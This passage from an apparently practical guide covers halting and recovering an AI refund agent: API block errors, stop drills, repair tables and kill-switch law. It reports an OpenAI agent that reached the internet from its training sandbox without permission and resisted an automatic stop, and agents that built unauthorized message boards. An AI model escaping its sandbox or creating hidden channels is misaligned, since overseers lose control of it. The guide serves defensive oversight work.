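The mechanisms in the first row let OpenAI recognise that a new request continues an earlier conversation. A developer whose software resends the whole conversation history with each request may receive an alert, but has to stop the run themselves. OpenAI warns that setting up alerts doesn't turn on automatic stopping.

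If OpenAI blocks a request before the reply begins, the software receives HTTP error 403 with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. Developers should test for that code, not the wording of the message. When a reply arrives in pieces, the error can also come after part of the output, so the shop's harness should not pay a refund based on an incomplete reply.

The error stops the model, but the developer's own software must also stop sending out actions from that conversation, and it shouldn't retry the blocked work automatically. The API has no general way to resume the conversation. Stopping also doesn't undo actions already taken, and the $80 may have been sent before the error arrives.

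When the alert's `request_paused` field is `true`, OpenAI has registered a block. According to OpenAI, this doesn't confirm that execution stopped or that anything was reversed, and developers should check their own task states and tool records. Of the four events, the field confirms only the order to stop. If a shop displayed "agent stopped" whenever the field was `true`, a ledger program and a mail sub-agent could still be running.

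### The stop that took two and a half hours

OpenAI had trouble stopping one of its own runs on September 20, 2026. An agent in a training sandbox reached the public internet without permission. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, gives the times from OpenAI's incident report:

| Time since the agent's first successful query | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | The monitoring raises an alert |
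| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges it |
| After the alert | The automatic stop, which should have ended the run, fails |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff end the run by hand |

机器之心's *OpenAI又停训了* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that there was confusion within the team about whether the run had stopped.

More than 90% of the time between the first query and the end of the run passed after a person had acknowledged the alert, so a perfect monitor would have saved only 12 minutes.

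OpenAI then paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and said it wouldn't resume training the model involved. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, OpenAI said it would restart the other work only after it had "validated that the gap is resolved" and carried out further red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards.

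### A drill for the shop

A rehearsal can find failures like the one in September. AI in Testing Daily suggests a small automated version. An agent starts a three-second write to a mock database, and the test cancels the run after one second. The test then monitors the database and the computer's list of processes for four seconds. It passes only if no write arrives and no process from the run remains.

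That covers the software but not the people. About once a quarter, the shop could run a longer drill on a test order, with a mock payment system that can't move money:

1. Start a refund run with a mail sub-agent, and make the mock payment system slow.
2. Raise an alert without warning the clerk on duty.
3. Let the clerk respond with the shop's normal instructions and tools.
4. After the stop order, send one more refund request with the run's number, and check that the gate refuses it.
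5. Have a second person confirm the stop from the outside systems, without relying on the agent's status display.

The deliberate late request matters because a drill in which nothing tries to write late can't show whether the fence works. The shop should record each interval separately, since a single total wouldn't show where the time went:

| Interval | Where to find its end |
|---|---|
| Alert to acknowledgement | The alert system |
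| Acknowledgement to stop order | The gate's log |
| Stop order to last model output | The harness's log |
| Stop order to last process ending | The operating system, read from outside the sandbox |
| Stop order to last accepted write | The payment system, the ledger and the mail server |
| Alert to confirmed stop | The second person's note |

If nobody can establish one of these times, the drill has failed, because staff would face the same uncertainty in a real emergency.

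The drill needs variations. In one, the shop switches off the automatic stop so that the clerk has to end the run by hand, as OpenAI's staff did. In another, the harness has frozen and can't pass on orders. The shop should also practice stopping the run before the payment, during it, and between the payment and the ledger entry.

How quickly a halt must take effect depends on what the agent can do in the meantime. The refund run takes about 22 seconds, so an agent working through a list could make about 400 refunds in two and a half hours, or $32,000 at $80 each. If the shop is willing to risk $800, or ten refunds, it has about 220 seconds from the first wrong refund to the last accepted one, including the time the monitor needs to detect the problem. A clerk who takes three minutes to acknowledge an alert would use up most of that time, so the shop would want the monitor to close the run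 at the gate automatically and the clerk to review the decision afterwards.

### Putting things right after a halt

Recovery starts with finding out what the run did. The agent's history is unreliable for the last few seconds of the run, because the harness may have ended before it recorded a result. The payment system, the ledger and the mail server record what they accepted, and the gate's log lists the requests to check against those records.

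Some effects can be reversed. Others need compensation, which is a further action that offsets the harm without undoing the original one.

| What the halted run left behind | Recovery |
|---|---|
| A proper refund with no ledger entry | Add the entry from the payment system's record, and tell the customer |
| A ledger entry for a refund that the payment system declined | Reverse it with a second entry |
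| A mail still in the queue | Delete it |
| A mail that has reached the customer and is wrong | Send a correction |
| A refund to a stranger's card | Ask the stranger or the bank for the money, pay the customer what she is owed, and record any loss |

For order 1182, the right course is to let the refund stand and add the missing ledger entry. The customer was owed her $80, and taking it back because the run ended badly would wrong her a second time. Under the assumptions used earlier, five out of six flags are false, so a program that automatically reversed the last refund of every halted run would mostly reverse correct refunds. The program can add the missing ledger entry on its own, but a clerk should decide whether to reverse the refund.

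Compensation is also a side effect, so it needs an idempotency key like any other payment. It should run under a new credential because the gate now rejects the old one.

Holding effects back can reduce the amount of repair. *Cordon* (2026) treats an agent's whole task as a database-style transaction, in which changes take effect together or not at all. It keeps changes in a provisional copy and delays irreversible effects until it can check the whole task, then releases or discards everything. If the shop held the refund, the ledger entry and the mail in this way, a stop before the release would leave nothing to repair. After the release, Cordon can only keep the records needed for compensation and recovery. The agent would also have to write its mail before the payment system had confirmed anything, the same difficulty that delaying monitors faced.

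*AIR* (2026), by Xiao, Sun and Chen, builds incident response into the agent's loop. As Crosley summarises it, the system detects an incident, guides the agent through containing the damage and recovering from it, and then writes a rule to prevent a repeat in future runs. If the refund agent noticed that its ledger entry was missing, it could add the entry and carry on without a halt.

Letting the agent do the cleanup suits honest mistakes, because the agent already has the context and anyone else would have to reconstruct it. According to its paper, AIR depends on well-designed rules and on the quality of the agent's reasoning. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may reason just as badly about the repair. If the shop halts a run because it no longer trusts the agent, the cleanup should go to a person or to a separate program with fixed steps.

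The cause of a failure needs attention before anyone starts new runs. In early July 2026, OpenAI's security team responded to an outage by removing exposed credentials and rebuilding a shared service, which also erased a message board that agents had set up there without permission. The leaders of the response didn't know how significant the board was, and the tests resumed. By July 8, agents had built another board. The shop would likewise keep the refund agent off until someone knows why the last run went wrong, because the next run will read the same customer's mail.

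### What the law asks for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies this requirement to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing that date to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

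High-risk systems include ones that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. A refund agent probably isn't one of them, but the idea of a safe state is still useful for it. Halting the agent between the payment and the ledger entry doesn't leave the shop in a safe state. For that, the stop procedure would have to add the missing entry, or at least show a warning that the ledger is incomplete.

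US proposals in 2026 focused on who may order a shutdown. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to slow down or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave companies in control of the switch. In an executive order signed on September 18, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, directed state officials to advance a kill switch for the most capable models and to check regularly that it works.

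Stan reports that experts doubt that a switch would be enough. Large models run in data centres around the world that are designed to keep working when one part fails, and the company that made a model may not control all of these centres. A shutdown order would then have to reach every operator, and someone would have to confirm that each one had complied.
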